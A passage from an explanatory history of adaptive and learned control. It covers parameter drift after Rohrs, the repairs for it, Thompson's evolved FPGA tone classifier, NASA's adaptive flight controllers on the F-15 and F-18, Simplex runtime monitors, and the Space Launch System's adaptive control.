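and unless that happens to be zero, the integrator turns it into a parameter that grows in proportion to time. In the one-gain example above, both signals were x, so the product was x². Rohrs and colleagues also found that the time to instability varied with the inverse square of the disturbance left in the output, which matches the formula for the simple plant. Filtering the disturbance therefore only buys time.

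Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues softened their conclusions between versions. In a 1983 report with the same title, they wrote that unless someone cured the adverse reaction to disturbances, the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". By 1985 they accepted the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a fallback controller already known to be stable.

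The journal followed the 1985 paper with a reply by Karl Johan Åström of the Lund Institute of Technology, who thought the infinite build-up in the learning rule explained only part of the problem. He argued that a constant command can identify only one parameter, while Rohrs's controller was adjusting two. The pair could therefore end up anywhere along a curve, and disturbances would push them along it until the gains were too large for the unmodelled dynamics. A low-frequency sine wave strong enough to dominate the noise would identify both gains and solve the problem. Åström's common-sense rule was "don't fit a model to bad data", so if the command was not informative enough, the controller could add a perturbation or stop learning.

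Anderson's answer was partly mathematical. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, he and his co-workers showed in 1986 that persistently exciting signals can make an adaptive system locally robust, even when the disturbance comes from the plant's unmodelled dynamics. In 2005 Anderson described the counterexample as having "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". That is a little unfair to the 1985 paper, whose conclusion covers only the algorithms as published.

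Rohrs and colleagues had anticipated the reply about excitation. They agreed that excitation could help, but warned that the margin of safety it provided might be extremely small. They also pointed out that the 16.1 radian-per-second sine wave that had destabilised their controller counts as exciting by the usual measure.

*On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) made this precise, using the same kind of slow-drift approximation as in the example above. For a single parameter, the criterion amounts to a sum over the signal's frequencies. Each term is the signal's energy at that frequency multiplied by the real part of the plant's response there, which is positive where the output moves broadly in step with the input and negative where it lags by more than a quarter of a cycle. Slow learning is stable if the sum is positive, but if it is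 negative the parameter drifts away, however slowly the system learns and however exciting the signal. The criterion applies only near a well-behaved starting point, in a plant that is already stable.

After this work the technical disagreement was fairly small, since Åström had also insisted that the excitation had to be at the right frequencies. The remaining question was a practical one about who chooses the signals. The designer can sometimes restrict the commands but cannot choose the disturbances, and Åström conceded that it was fair to question whether anyone can prescribe the commands. On this point Rohrs had the stronger argument, at least for controllers that spend most of their time holding something still.

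### The repairs

Three of the repairs stop drift by changing the learning rule. A dead zone suspends learning while the error is below a threshold. Leakage constantly pulls the parameter back towards zero or another safe value. Projection keeps the parameter within a range the designer sets in advance.

Each of these fixes works in the one-gain example. With leakage, the rule becomes k′ = x² − 0.001k. Since x ≈ 1/k, the gain stops changing when 1/k² = 0.001k, which gives k³ = 1,000 and k = 10, half the value at which the loop becomes unstable. If the disturbance is three times as large as the designer expected, x ≈ 3/k and the gain would not level off until about 20.8, which is past the stability limit of 20.

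| Repair | Learning rule | Disturbance of 1 | Disturbance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | k′ = x² | Unstable after about 2,700 s | Unstable after about 300 s |
| Dead zone | k′ = x², only while x is above 0.1 | k stops at 10 | Unstable, since k would have to reach 30 |
| Leakage | k′ = x² − 0.001k | k settles at 10 | Unstable, since k heads for 20.8 |
| Projection | k′ = x², with k capped at 15 | k stops at 15 | k stops at 15 |

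The dead zone and the leakage fail because the designer chose their settings for a particular size of disturbance. Projection still works, but only because the designer knew that 15 was safe, which requires some knowledge of the lags missing from the model.

A dead zone also leaves a permanent error uncorrected. Tsakalis simulated a plant that alternated between 85 time units of quiet operation with a disturbance and 15 units of large commands without one. A dead zone greatly reduced the bursts, but the error during the large commands came close to 2. If the plant changes over time, a dead zone gives no guarantee about the size of the errors, because the true parameters can change during quiet operation without producing an error to learn from.

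Vladimir Yakubovich published learning algorithms with dead zones in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and extended them to adaptive control in the 1970s, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov. A reviewer of Anderson's 1985 paper remarked that bursting did not occur with the algorithms in a 1981 book Yakubovich co-wrote. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) also uses a dead zone, raising the gain only while a measure of the plant's deviation exceeds a threshold. In simulation, the gain did not drift under a persistent disturbance, and the controller used less control effort than one with leakage.

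Leakage can also cause bursts of error, because it pulls the gain down even when the gain is right. If the plant needs some minimum gain to be stable, the gain can sink below it during a long quiet period. The error then grows until learning pushes the gain up again. Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (the technical name for this kind of leakage), showed that leakage alone can cause bursting. Kuznetsov and Piccardi (1994), in *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system*, found that a simple controller with leakage always stayed within bounds, as the theory predicted, but that a periodic input could make it behave chaotically.

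How well projection works depends on the range the designer allows for each parameter. In Tsakalis's simulations, the ideal values of the two parameters were 1 and −1, but the designer allowed the second to go as high as 4. During the quiet phase, the disturbance acted like extra stabilising feedback, so the controller adapted to counteract it, and its parameters moved to about (1, 4). This setting was unstable once the disturbance stopped, and the plant's output showed a burst at the start of every busy phase.

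Tsakalis's own remedy shrank the permitted parameter range during operation by ruling out values that the data contradicted. Bursts after the first one were small, and no lasting error remained once the disturbance was gone. The method needed more computation and more advance knowledge than either of the simpler repairs, and it worked only for plants that do not change. Much of the narrowing also depended on data from the first large burst. When he reordered the phases to avoid that burst, the range stayed much wider.

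*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) gives the strongest later result on the Rohrs problem. It proves that a suitable projection keeps all the signals in a simple adaptive system bounded for any command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. This rules out runaway growth but not bursts, because the bound may be large.

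Adding excitation improves the data without changing the learning rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov show that, for one standard design, the level of excitation must exceed the largest disturbance multiplied by a constant that depends on the design. If it doesn't, the parameter can drift to infinity. The drawback is that the controller has to keep probing the plant. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) reduces the probing by letting the signal fade as the estimates improve. The signal has to fade more slowly than the uncertainty in the estimates, or they never reach their true values, so learning takes longer than it would under constant probing. Probing can also backfire with a rule such as k′ = x², which would treat the probing signal as error and raise the gain faster.

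The remaining option is to switch learning off once the controller is good enough. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) tested this on a half-metre aluminium beam clamped at one end. One shaker vibrated the beam at 20 cycles per second, and an adaptive controller with 30 parameters drove a second shaker to cancel the motion at the tip. If learning continued after the controller had reduced the vibration, the parameters drifted and the vibration came back.

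They then added a rule that froze the parameters whenever a running average of the vibration fell below a threshold. The average covered about one cycle, so unlike an ordinary dead zone, the rule did not trigger each time the beam swung through its resting position. With this rule, the parameters stopped drifting and the vibration stayed low. This is good evidence for one beam shaken at one frequency, but a mathematical guarantee for more general conditions is still future work.

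Paredes Salazar and Goel's rule ends the freeze and restarts learning whenever the average rises back above the threshold. Someone still has to set that threshold, and if it is lower than any average the controller can reach, learning never stops.

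## An evolved circuit that engineers could not fully explain, 1996 to 1999

The adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s had a few parameters that engineers could read at any time, but the parameters drifted. In 1996, Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* described a circuit whose settings did not change in use. It did its job almost perfectly, but nobody could explain how it worked.

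The circuit was a signal classifier that distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It was not a controller, because its output did not affect the tone it received next. It is still relevant to learned controllers because an automatic search chose its internal structure purely by scoring its behaviour, much as training chooses the weights of a neural network. Thompson, who worked at the University of Sussex, had used a similar search in 1995 to produce control hardware for a physical robot, according to *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* by Garvie, Flascher and colleagues.

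### The experiment

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. It had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could compute a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner, where 18 bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so a computer could safely test any such string.

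The computer ran a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. It generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip and scored the resulting circuit.
3. It kept the best string unchanged and produced 49 new ones from the better scorers, often by splicing two together, with an average of 2.7 random changes per string.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for about 5,000 generations.

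At five seconds per test, this comes to about two weeks of testing. Thompson worked on another project in the meantime.

The output was supposed to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would have been trivial with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. One cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long as a cell takes to respond. swisswuff.ch's *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a repost of an early magazine article, says the task appeared impossible for a human designer. Thompson, who was more cautious, reported that many people had thought it could not be done. He claimed that the result used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

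Each test played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was proportional to

| k₁ × (total output during 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total output during 10 kHz bursts) |

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that differ by less than 1%. Thompson had to tune them. When he set both to 1, small measurement effects gave a positive score to useless circuits that merely copied the input to the output, and the search could not get past them. An earlier rule, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed too. The score was in effect the whole specification, and it covered only the output.

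The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one was roughly copying its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for the lower tone and mostly low for the higher one. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular retelling, gives a success rate of more than 50% at this stage, but Thompson's paper contains no success rates, and his score measured voltages, not correct answers. By generation 2,800, the outputs had swapped, which the formula allowed because it used an absolute value. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

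As the circuit evolved, its output went through waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is an amplifier with so much gain that its output normally sits at one extreme or the other. Designers follow rules that give gates time to settle, so they can treat every signal as a 0 or a 1. The genetic algorithm was not bound by these rules, so it also tried circuits full of feedback loops and intermediate voltages.

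### Finding the working part

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped it (held its output at a constant 0 or 1) and tested the circuit again. The program kept the clamp if the score did not drop and removed it otherwise, then tried another cell. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some retellings give a larger number, such as the 37 logic gates in a forum comment by rkagerer.

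Some cells in one corner contributed so little that no test detected the loss of any single one, yet clamping all of them did noticeable damage. For these cells, Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. Anyone who tests a complicated system by removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter in the same way.

Some of the 32 cells had no connecting path to the output. Their importance varied, although Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) calls such parts essential. Clamping one in the top-left corner produced stray pulses or a slight delay, while clamping one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though its logic output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that neighbouring cells were affecting each other through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

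A well-known story about an evolved circuit that turned into a radio comes from a different experiment. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Thompson's colleague Paul Layzell was trying to evolve a circuit that would oscillate at a chosen frequency. The search instead produced one that picked up the hum of a nearby computer and passed it to the oscilloscope.

### Temperature, position and other chips

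Thompson's finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin around the two tones. These limits shifted with temperature. The circuit worked perfectly within 5°C of 31.2°C, the range the chip had stayed in during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output sometimes dropped to 0 volts during the higher tone. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output sometimes jumped to 5 volts during the lower tone. These errors are an example of environment shift in a frozen system. The circuit had no clock, so its only measure of time was the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

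Thompson also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson did not test a second chip in the 1996 paper. He and Layzell did so later and found that performance was worse there, though they did not report complete failure. In their survey *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley call the design "not portable", which is a rather strong description given the 7% loss when it was moved within the same chip.

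Other evolved circuits have worked less well when moved to another chip. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, found that the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on the temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. They had already shown that supposedly identical chips vary, using a simple hand-designed ring of gates that ran at 9.37 million cycles per second on one chip and 9.91 million on another, a difference of about 6%. Digital designers normally use a clock so that such differences don't matter.

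The tone experiment can be repeated. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new tone discriminator on a modern chip, and *Evolution in Materio* describes one that separated 100 Hz from 5 kHz using a physical material instead of a chip, though not every attempt succeeded. Because these are new circuits on new hardware, they cannot show how the 1996 circuit measured time.

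Thompson addressed the sensitivity by making the tests harder. Gordon and Bentley report that he continued the evolution on five chips at once, at the limits of the temperature, power supply and other conditions that he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Some robustness emerged in four out of five cases. In a further experiment, he and Layzell tested circuits under a similar range of conditions and also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly, although nobody had required a design that could be simulated. Because the experiment added the clock and the harder tests together, it does not show which of them led to a circuit that could be simulated.

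### The 1999 analysis

Thompson and Layzell spent months trying to explain the original circuit and published their analysis in 1999. Engineers usually explain a machine by dividing it into parts with separate functions, but an evolved circuit may not have such parts. Thompson and Layzell therefore focused on narrower questions that would matter to a user, above all whether the circuit would keep working.

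Layzell (1998) had complained in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that test equipment could reach only a small region of such chips. Thompson and Layzell could route an internal signal to an outside pin, but doing so sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour they wanted to observe.

They began by assuming that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram had feedback loops that broke the rules of digital design. An AND gate with one input at 0 gives 0 whatever its other input is. When the tone went high, gates with this property blocked every loop in parts A and B. Both parts settled into fixed values within 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and kept them until the tone went low. Part C, a loop that held the circuit's output, did not change either.

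Thompson and Layzell then noticed that the output changed only when the tone went from high to low. A single high pulse was enough to determine the output. A pulse of 50 microseconds, half a cycle of the higher tone, gave one output, and a pulse of 500 microseconds gave the other. The correct output appeared within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. It therefore depended on the length of the pulse, although nothing in the circuit seemed to be happening during that time.

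They found this hard to believe and tested it in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Measuring power consumption | It fell to its idle level during a pulse |
| Routing internal signals to a pin, one at a time | No activity in any feedback loop during a pulse |
| Adding a detector for very short electrical spikes | It caught none in the loops |
| Simulating the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances | The simulation never separated the tones, but it settled about as fast as the real circuit |
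| Rebuilding the circuit from separate small chips | The copy did not work, and was also inactive during a pulse |
| Tracing the circuit's ancestors | The first one to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates that depended on the pulse's length |

The best clue came from the circuit's immediate ancestor, which had an identical logic diagram but always oscillated at the same rate. The two circuits differed in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. The final circuit therefore measured the pulse through a physical effect that the logic diagram left out.

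These tests allowed Thompson and Layzell to explain most of the circuit. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C convert about the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. This requires precise delays on the connections from A to B and C, and the unconnected cells all lay on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, so the cells' role was to fine-tune the delays. Rkagerer attributed the cells' influence to electromagnetic interference in the comment. That was one of Thompson's guesses in 1996, but the later work established only that the cells affected timing, not the physical cause.

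The engineers could not explain how the length of the pulse set the starting state of part A. They ruled out hidden activity in the circuit, the chip heating itself, and gates hovering between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. Gordon and Bentley's later survey still described some of the mechanisms as not completely understood. By then the manufacturer had stopped making the chip, as Whitley and colleagues recount.

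### Why long-term failure was unlikely

Although Thompson and Layzell could not fully explain the circuit, they could still answer the practical question of whether it would keep working over a long run. A genetic algorithm needs short tests, and a five-second test would miss a circuit that ran normally for a long time and then misbehaved, as adaptive controllers do when they burst.

Let s be the logical state of parts A and B at the start of a cycle. In most circuits with feedback,

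next s = F(s, input)

so a small deviation in one cycle can feed into the next and grow. In Thompson's circuit, a high input forces s to the same value, s*, whatever it was before, and the rule becomes

next s = F(s*, input)

Nothing builds up from one cycle to the next, and the circuit starts every cycle in the same way. A five-second test included about 2,500 cycles of the lower tone and 25,000 of the higher one, so it had already covered a great many of these starts. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was very unlikely.

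This is a good argument, and most of it does not depend on understanding the unexplained timing effect. But that effect is a kind of memory, because it preserves the length of a pulse, and resetting the logic may not erase it. If some charge lingered from one cycle to the next, it could accumulate. One of Thompson and Layzell's measurements is evidence against this. The circuit responded correctly to a pulse with only 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side, so a very short gap was enough to restart its timing. The reset also does not protect against heat or ageing, which they treated as a separate problem.

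The argument does not apply to systems that learn during use, because a learned parameter has to retain information over time. In the one-gain example, where the loop became unstable at a gain of 20, an operator could imitate Thompson's circuit by setting the gain back to 1 every ten minutes, but each reset would erase what the controller had learned. With a disturbance of 1, the gain would reach only about 12 between resets, which is safe. With a disturbance three times as large, it would reach 20 in about five minutes, before the first reset.

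A frozen controller without memory automatically meets the condition. NVIDIA's steering network processed each frame separately, so internal errors could not build up between frames. Small steering errors can still accumulate in the car's position on the road, because each position depends on the last. Thompson and Layzell did not have to consider this kind of feedback, because their circuit's output had no effect on which tone came next. Analysing a controller also requires analysing the plant, which is the physical system it controls.

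Many controllers also benefit from memory. In 2020 Garvie and colleagues, including Thompson, evolved circuits on an array of 256 transistors to steer a small wheeled robot with noisy sensors. The robot learned to avoid obstacles in every run with the full array. When they replaced the transistors with simple threshold units, whose output depended only on the current input, every run failed. With units whose output also depended on the recent past, five of ten runs succeeded, and a small neural network with the same property succeeded every time. The evidence comes from one robot and one set of tasks, and NVIDIA's network worked without memory, but it suggests that requiring a controller to reset itself may make it control less well.

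Garvie and colleagues analyzed their circuits and reached what they called a "first pass" understanding, but simplified versions did not behave quite like the originals. One circuit steered a robot through a maze partly by turning it in a wide curve and straightening its path when a sensor detected some white cylinders. To check that the circuit had not merely learned the layout, they moved the target and removed part of a barrier, and the robot still reached the target. They tested this only on a few layouts, whereas the reset in Thompson's circuit happens in every cycle of the tone.

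## Neural flight controllers and the turn to simpler designs, 1999 to 2014

A controller that clears its own state in every cycle, as Thompson's circuit did, cannot adjust to damage, which aircraft controllers sometimes need to do. In 1984 a B-1A bomber crashed after its crew changed the sweep of its wings without transferring fuel to match, which left the aircraft too unstable for its control system to handle. NASA tested a controller that kept learning in flight, the Intelligent Flight Control System, on a heavily modified F-15 to find out whether such a controller could save an aircraft in that position.

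### Seven weights on an F-15

Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes how the system worked:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would produce.
2. A conventional controller used simplified equations of the aircraft to work out how far to move the control surfaces.
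3. A feedback loop corrected the remaining gap between the actual and the desired rotation.
4. A neural network added its own correction, and learned from whatever error was left.

The network did not try to work out what had broken. It responded only to the error.

It was also very small. The engineers had removed the terms that multiplied inputs together, partly to make the network easier to analyse, so its output was just a weighted sum. Roll, pitch and yaw each had a separate network, and the one for pitch had seven weights:

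| Weight | What it multiplied |
|---|---|
| 1 | The pitch command |
| 2 | The current pitch error |
| 3 | The accumulated pitch error |
| 4 | A signal from the roll axis |
| 5 | A signal from the yaw axis |
| 6 | A constant, which could retrim the aircraft |
| 7 | The angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) |

Changing the first three weights had the same effect as changing gains in the conventional controller, and the seventh weight added a new feedback path. An engineer could therefore say what each weight did, which nobody could do for the 250,000 parameters of NVIDIA's steering network.

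The system updated each weight 80 times a second by the rule

rate of change of weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight)

where G sets the speed of learning and L the strength of a damping term. The first product, error times signal, is of the kind that caused the drift in Rohrs's simulations. The F-15 had three safeguards against it.

The damping term is a form of leakage that acts only while there is an error, so the weights do not fade during calm flight. If the error keeps the same sign and the input is constant, the term stops the weight from growing once its size reaches the input divided by L, however large the error is.

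Dead zones addressed the slow wind-up that small errors cause in ordinary flight. To set them, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft, recorded the errors, and allowed learning only when errors were at least 20% larger than those. Fixed limits on the weights were the last defence, in case a weight grew out of control for a reason the other two safeguards did not cover.

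Some drift still occurred. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues reproduce a record of simulator runs with no failure, in which four of the yaw weights kept growing until each run ended. The weights stayed well below 1, and the aircraft's motion barely changed when the pilot disengaged the network. But the runs were short, so they are weak evidence of what would happen on a long flight.

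### Closer tracking and a shrinking margin

The F-15 had canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which moved automatically with the angle of attack. To simulate a failure, the engineers multiplied this movement by a negative number, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. With a multiplier of −1.75 and no learning, the aircraft was only just stable.

Bosworth measured two margins. The gain margin here is how far the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. An unstable airframe needs a minimum gain to stay under control, though a high gain can also destabilise an aircraft. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle. The table converts Bosworth's gain margins from decibels to percentages.

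| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without learning | Gain margin with learning | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

The improvement was large, and it was greatest where the failure was worst. The figures with learning are approximate, though. Such margins apply to a system that does not change, so Bosworth fixed the weights at their average values during the measurement, a choice described in the paper as somewhat arbitrary.

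Ideally, the weights would have settled after a few manoeuvres, but with the larger failures they did not. The last manoeuvre in the test sequence was a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. No aircraft can follow the fastest movements, but the network still learned from the resulting errors. When the pilot repeated the sweep at a multiplier of −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights moved further, and the first one hit its lower limit.

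This resembled the one-gain example, where the error kept shrinking until the loop went unstable. After the second sweep, the F-15 matched its reference model more closely, but its loop gain had also risen, which reduced how much further it could rise before the loop became unstable. A resonance was also starting to appear at about 15 radians per second, and further learning might eventually have set the airframe vibrating. The learning rule did not measure stability, so the network could not react until oscillations had begun.

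Pilots do not normally make frequency sweeps, but Bosworth points out that a gust, an emergency manoeuvre or a pilot's abrupt reaction to a failure could have a similar effect, and the system was meant for these situations. The paper suggests feeding a measurement of the margin into the learning rule, or letting the reference model become less demanding.

Being able to read the weights helped less than one might expect. Of the four weights that mattered for this failure, only the second changed in clear proportion to the failure's severity.

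### Three designs on an F-18

In 2009 NASA asked industry, universities and other agencies what it should test next. One theme in the replies was that simpler adaptive controllers might be easier to verify, meaning to show by analysis and testing that they will behave properly. Verification mattered in practice because the US aviation regulator had not yet certified an adaptive controller for any commercial aircraft. NASA put three designs on an F-18 fighter. *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) reports that NASA completed ten research flights in 2011.

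All three designs added corrections to the same conventional controller. The simplest had one effective adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll, and a basic learning rule that multiplied the error by the measured rotation. In a simulator, this design sometimes over-adapted when the pilot made rapid commands, until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. To address this, the middle design added a damping term and slowed the learning during large motions, while keeping the same two parameters. The most complex design added one more parameter in each axis to cancel outside disturbances, for a total of four.

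Test pilots chased another aircraft or flew in formation with it, then rated their own aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. A rating of 3 or better means the handling needs no improvement. The results below come from *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* (Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues) and a companion paper, *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* (Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues).

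| Simulated failure | Pilots | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for the adaptive designs | The two designs with fewer parameters stayed satisfactory. The most complex one got a 5 for manoeuvring onto the target |
| Pitch damping cut by 80% | 2 | All three designs helped in manoeuvring onto the target, by similar amounts. Fine tracking hardly improved |
| Roll damping cut by 117%, so that rolls fed themselves | 2 | All three helped in manoeuvring into position. The most complex design restored satisfactory fine tracking |
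| Sideways stick movements also commanded pitch | 3 | Ratings generally improved with complexity. In fine tracking, the most complex design matched a healthy aircraft |
| Left tail surface frozen | 2 | Little change |

The most serious incident involved the middle design and the roll-damping failure. The aircraft was flying behind another, whose wingtip vortex pushed it into a steady roll and gave the roll error a constant bias. The parameter had been at exactly the right value to cancel the failure, but the learning rule multiplied the biased error by the roll rate, and the parameter moved to zero. About two seconds later it moved again, to a value of the right size but the wrong sign, which doubled the effect of the failure. The aircraft began a severe rolling oscillation that the pilot's corrections helped to sustain.

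A persistent disturbance had also made Rohrs's controller drift, but that took many minutes of simulated time, while the drift on the F-18 took seconds. Hanson and colleagues recommended filtering out the constant part of the signals before using them to adjust the roll parameter, as they already did in pitch.

The complex design had a different fault. Its extra pitch parameter should have stayed near zero on a healthy aircraft, but it oscillated during aggressive manoeuvres. The oscillation changed how the aircraft responded to the stick while the pilot was using it, so the pilot overshot the target and made bigger corrections. These increased the error used to adjust the parameter. The pilot had to ease off and let the motion die away.

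The simplest design, which lacked the extra protections, showed no significant side effects in these flights. The middle design had a protection that slowed its learning during large motions, but learning sped up again whenever the motion passed through zero. This made a pitch parameter jump around for one pilot after the tail-surface failure. Schaefer and colleagues found in simulation that further tuning could largely fix the problem.

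Good tracking also did not guarantee good handling. With the pitch-damping failure, one pilot using the middle design tracked a target about as accurately as in a healthy aircraft, but rated the handling worse, at 5 instead of 2. The roll parameter had been drifting, and the aircraft's nose was tracing a figure of eight.

Schaefer and colleagues conclude that a designer can trade some performance for easier verification. In the test where the stick commands interfered with each other, the simplest design removed about 25% of the unwanted pitching and the most complex about 50%. They add that the largest increase in testing effort probably comes from using any adaptive controller, however simple. If so, going from four parameters to two saves less testing effort than it appears to.

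The evidence that complexity improves performance is fairly weak. It comes mostly from this one failure, which the extra parameter happened to suit, and from ratings by two or three pilots. Schaefer and colleagues also had no way to measure complexity. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues tried to fill that gap in *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls* (2014), with a metric covering the F-18 and F-15 designs.

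The case for simplicity looks stronger. Miller reports that the F-18 designs improved performance and handling about as much as the F-15's network had, with far less complexity. The comparison is rough because the aircraft and most of the failures were different, but it gave little reason to go back to seven weights per axis.

### A monitor and a fallback controller

Another approach is to make a learned controller acceptable without having to verify it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It is known as the Simplex architecture and belongs to a broader family of methods called runtime assurance.

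Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can run the fast program anyway, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or the time runs out. The result is always correct, even if the fast program has many mistakes.

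There is usually no such check for a controller's command, because nobody can say in advance what the correct command is. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. Let x be the state of the plant, and let V(x) be a function that always falls while the fallback controller is in charge, like the V in the stability proof for the one-gain controller. Choose a number c small enough that the fallback never needs more than the actuators can deliver anywhere in the region

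V(x) ≤ c

This is the recovery region. Before carrying out each command from the learned controller, the monitor predicts the next state. If the predicted state lies inside the region, the command goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over and V decreases, so the plant cannot leave the region. This guarantee holds however opaque the learned controller is, and even if it drifts.

Sha writes that engineers still have to prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that the fallback will run in time, and that it will work. His example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated and new. A second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had then been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

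The weak point is the recovery region, because engineers calculate it from a model of the plant. Take a car with a learned controller, and a fallback that simply brakes. If the brakes can slow the car by b metres per second every second, a car travelling at speed v can stop within a distance d when

v² / 2b ≤ d

On a dry road, where the braking deceleration b is 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 49 metres to stop from 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h). A monitor built on that figure will let the learned controller keep driving until the obstacle is 49 metres away. On a wet road, where b is only 4, the car needs 98 metres, so it will hit the obstacle at about 20 metres per second even though the monitor and the fallback both work as designed.

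NASA's engineers faced a version of this problem on the F-15, where the network ran on a single processor with no backup. They worried that a fault could send a control surface hard over. Their first monitor returned the aircraft to conventional control whenever a measurement such as acceleration passed a fixed limit. Larson and colleagues simulated a hard-over command in pitch. The monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

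The replacement monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It placed a window around each command. The command could change at any speed inside the window, but the window itself moved slowly. A command that kept moving in one direction soon reached the edge, where the system limited it and signalled the network to stop learning. If the command kept pushing against the edge for another 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, conventional control took over. This kept the simulated pitch-up to about 2.3 g. The replacement was sometimes too strict, and in a few simulated cases it disconnected the network almost as soon as the network was engaged.

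A fallback is also a particular problem for controllers meant to cope with damage, because the conventional controller suits a healthy aircraft and damage can shrink or eliminate its recovery region. The monitor may then hand over to a controller that cannot fly the aircraft, just when learning would be most useful.

### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System rocket has a still simpler form of adaptation. A conventional controller steers the rocket, using gains from a table, and the adaptive part multiplies its commands by a single number in each axis. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give the rule, which in simplified form is

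multiplier = 1 + (a measure of tracking error) − (a measure of vibration)

followed by upper and lower limits and a filter that smooths the changes. If the rocket responds sluggishly, the multiplier rises. If rapid oscillations appear in the steering commands, perhaps because the rocket is bending or its fuel is sloshing, the multiplier falls. Otherwise it returns to 1.

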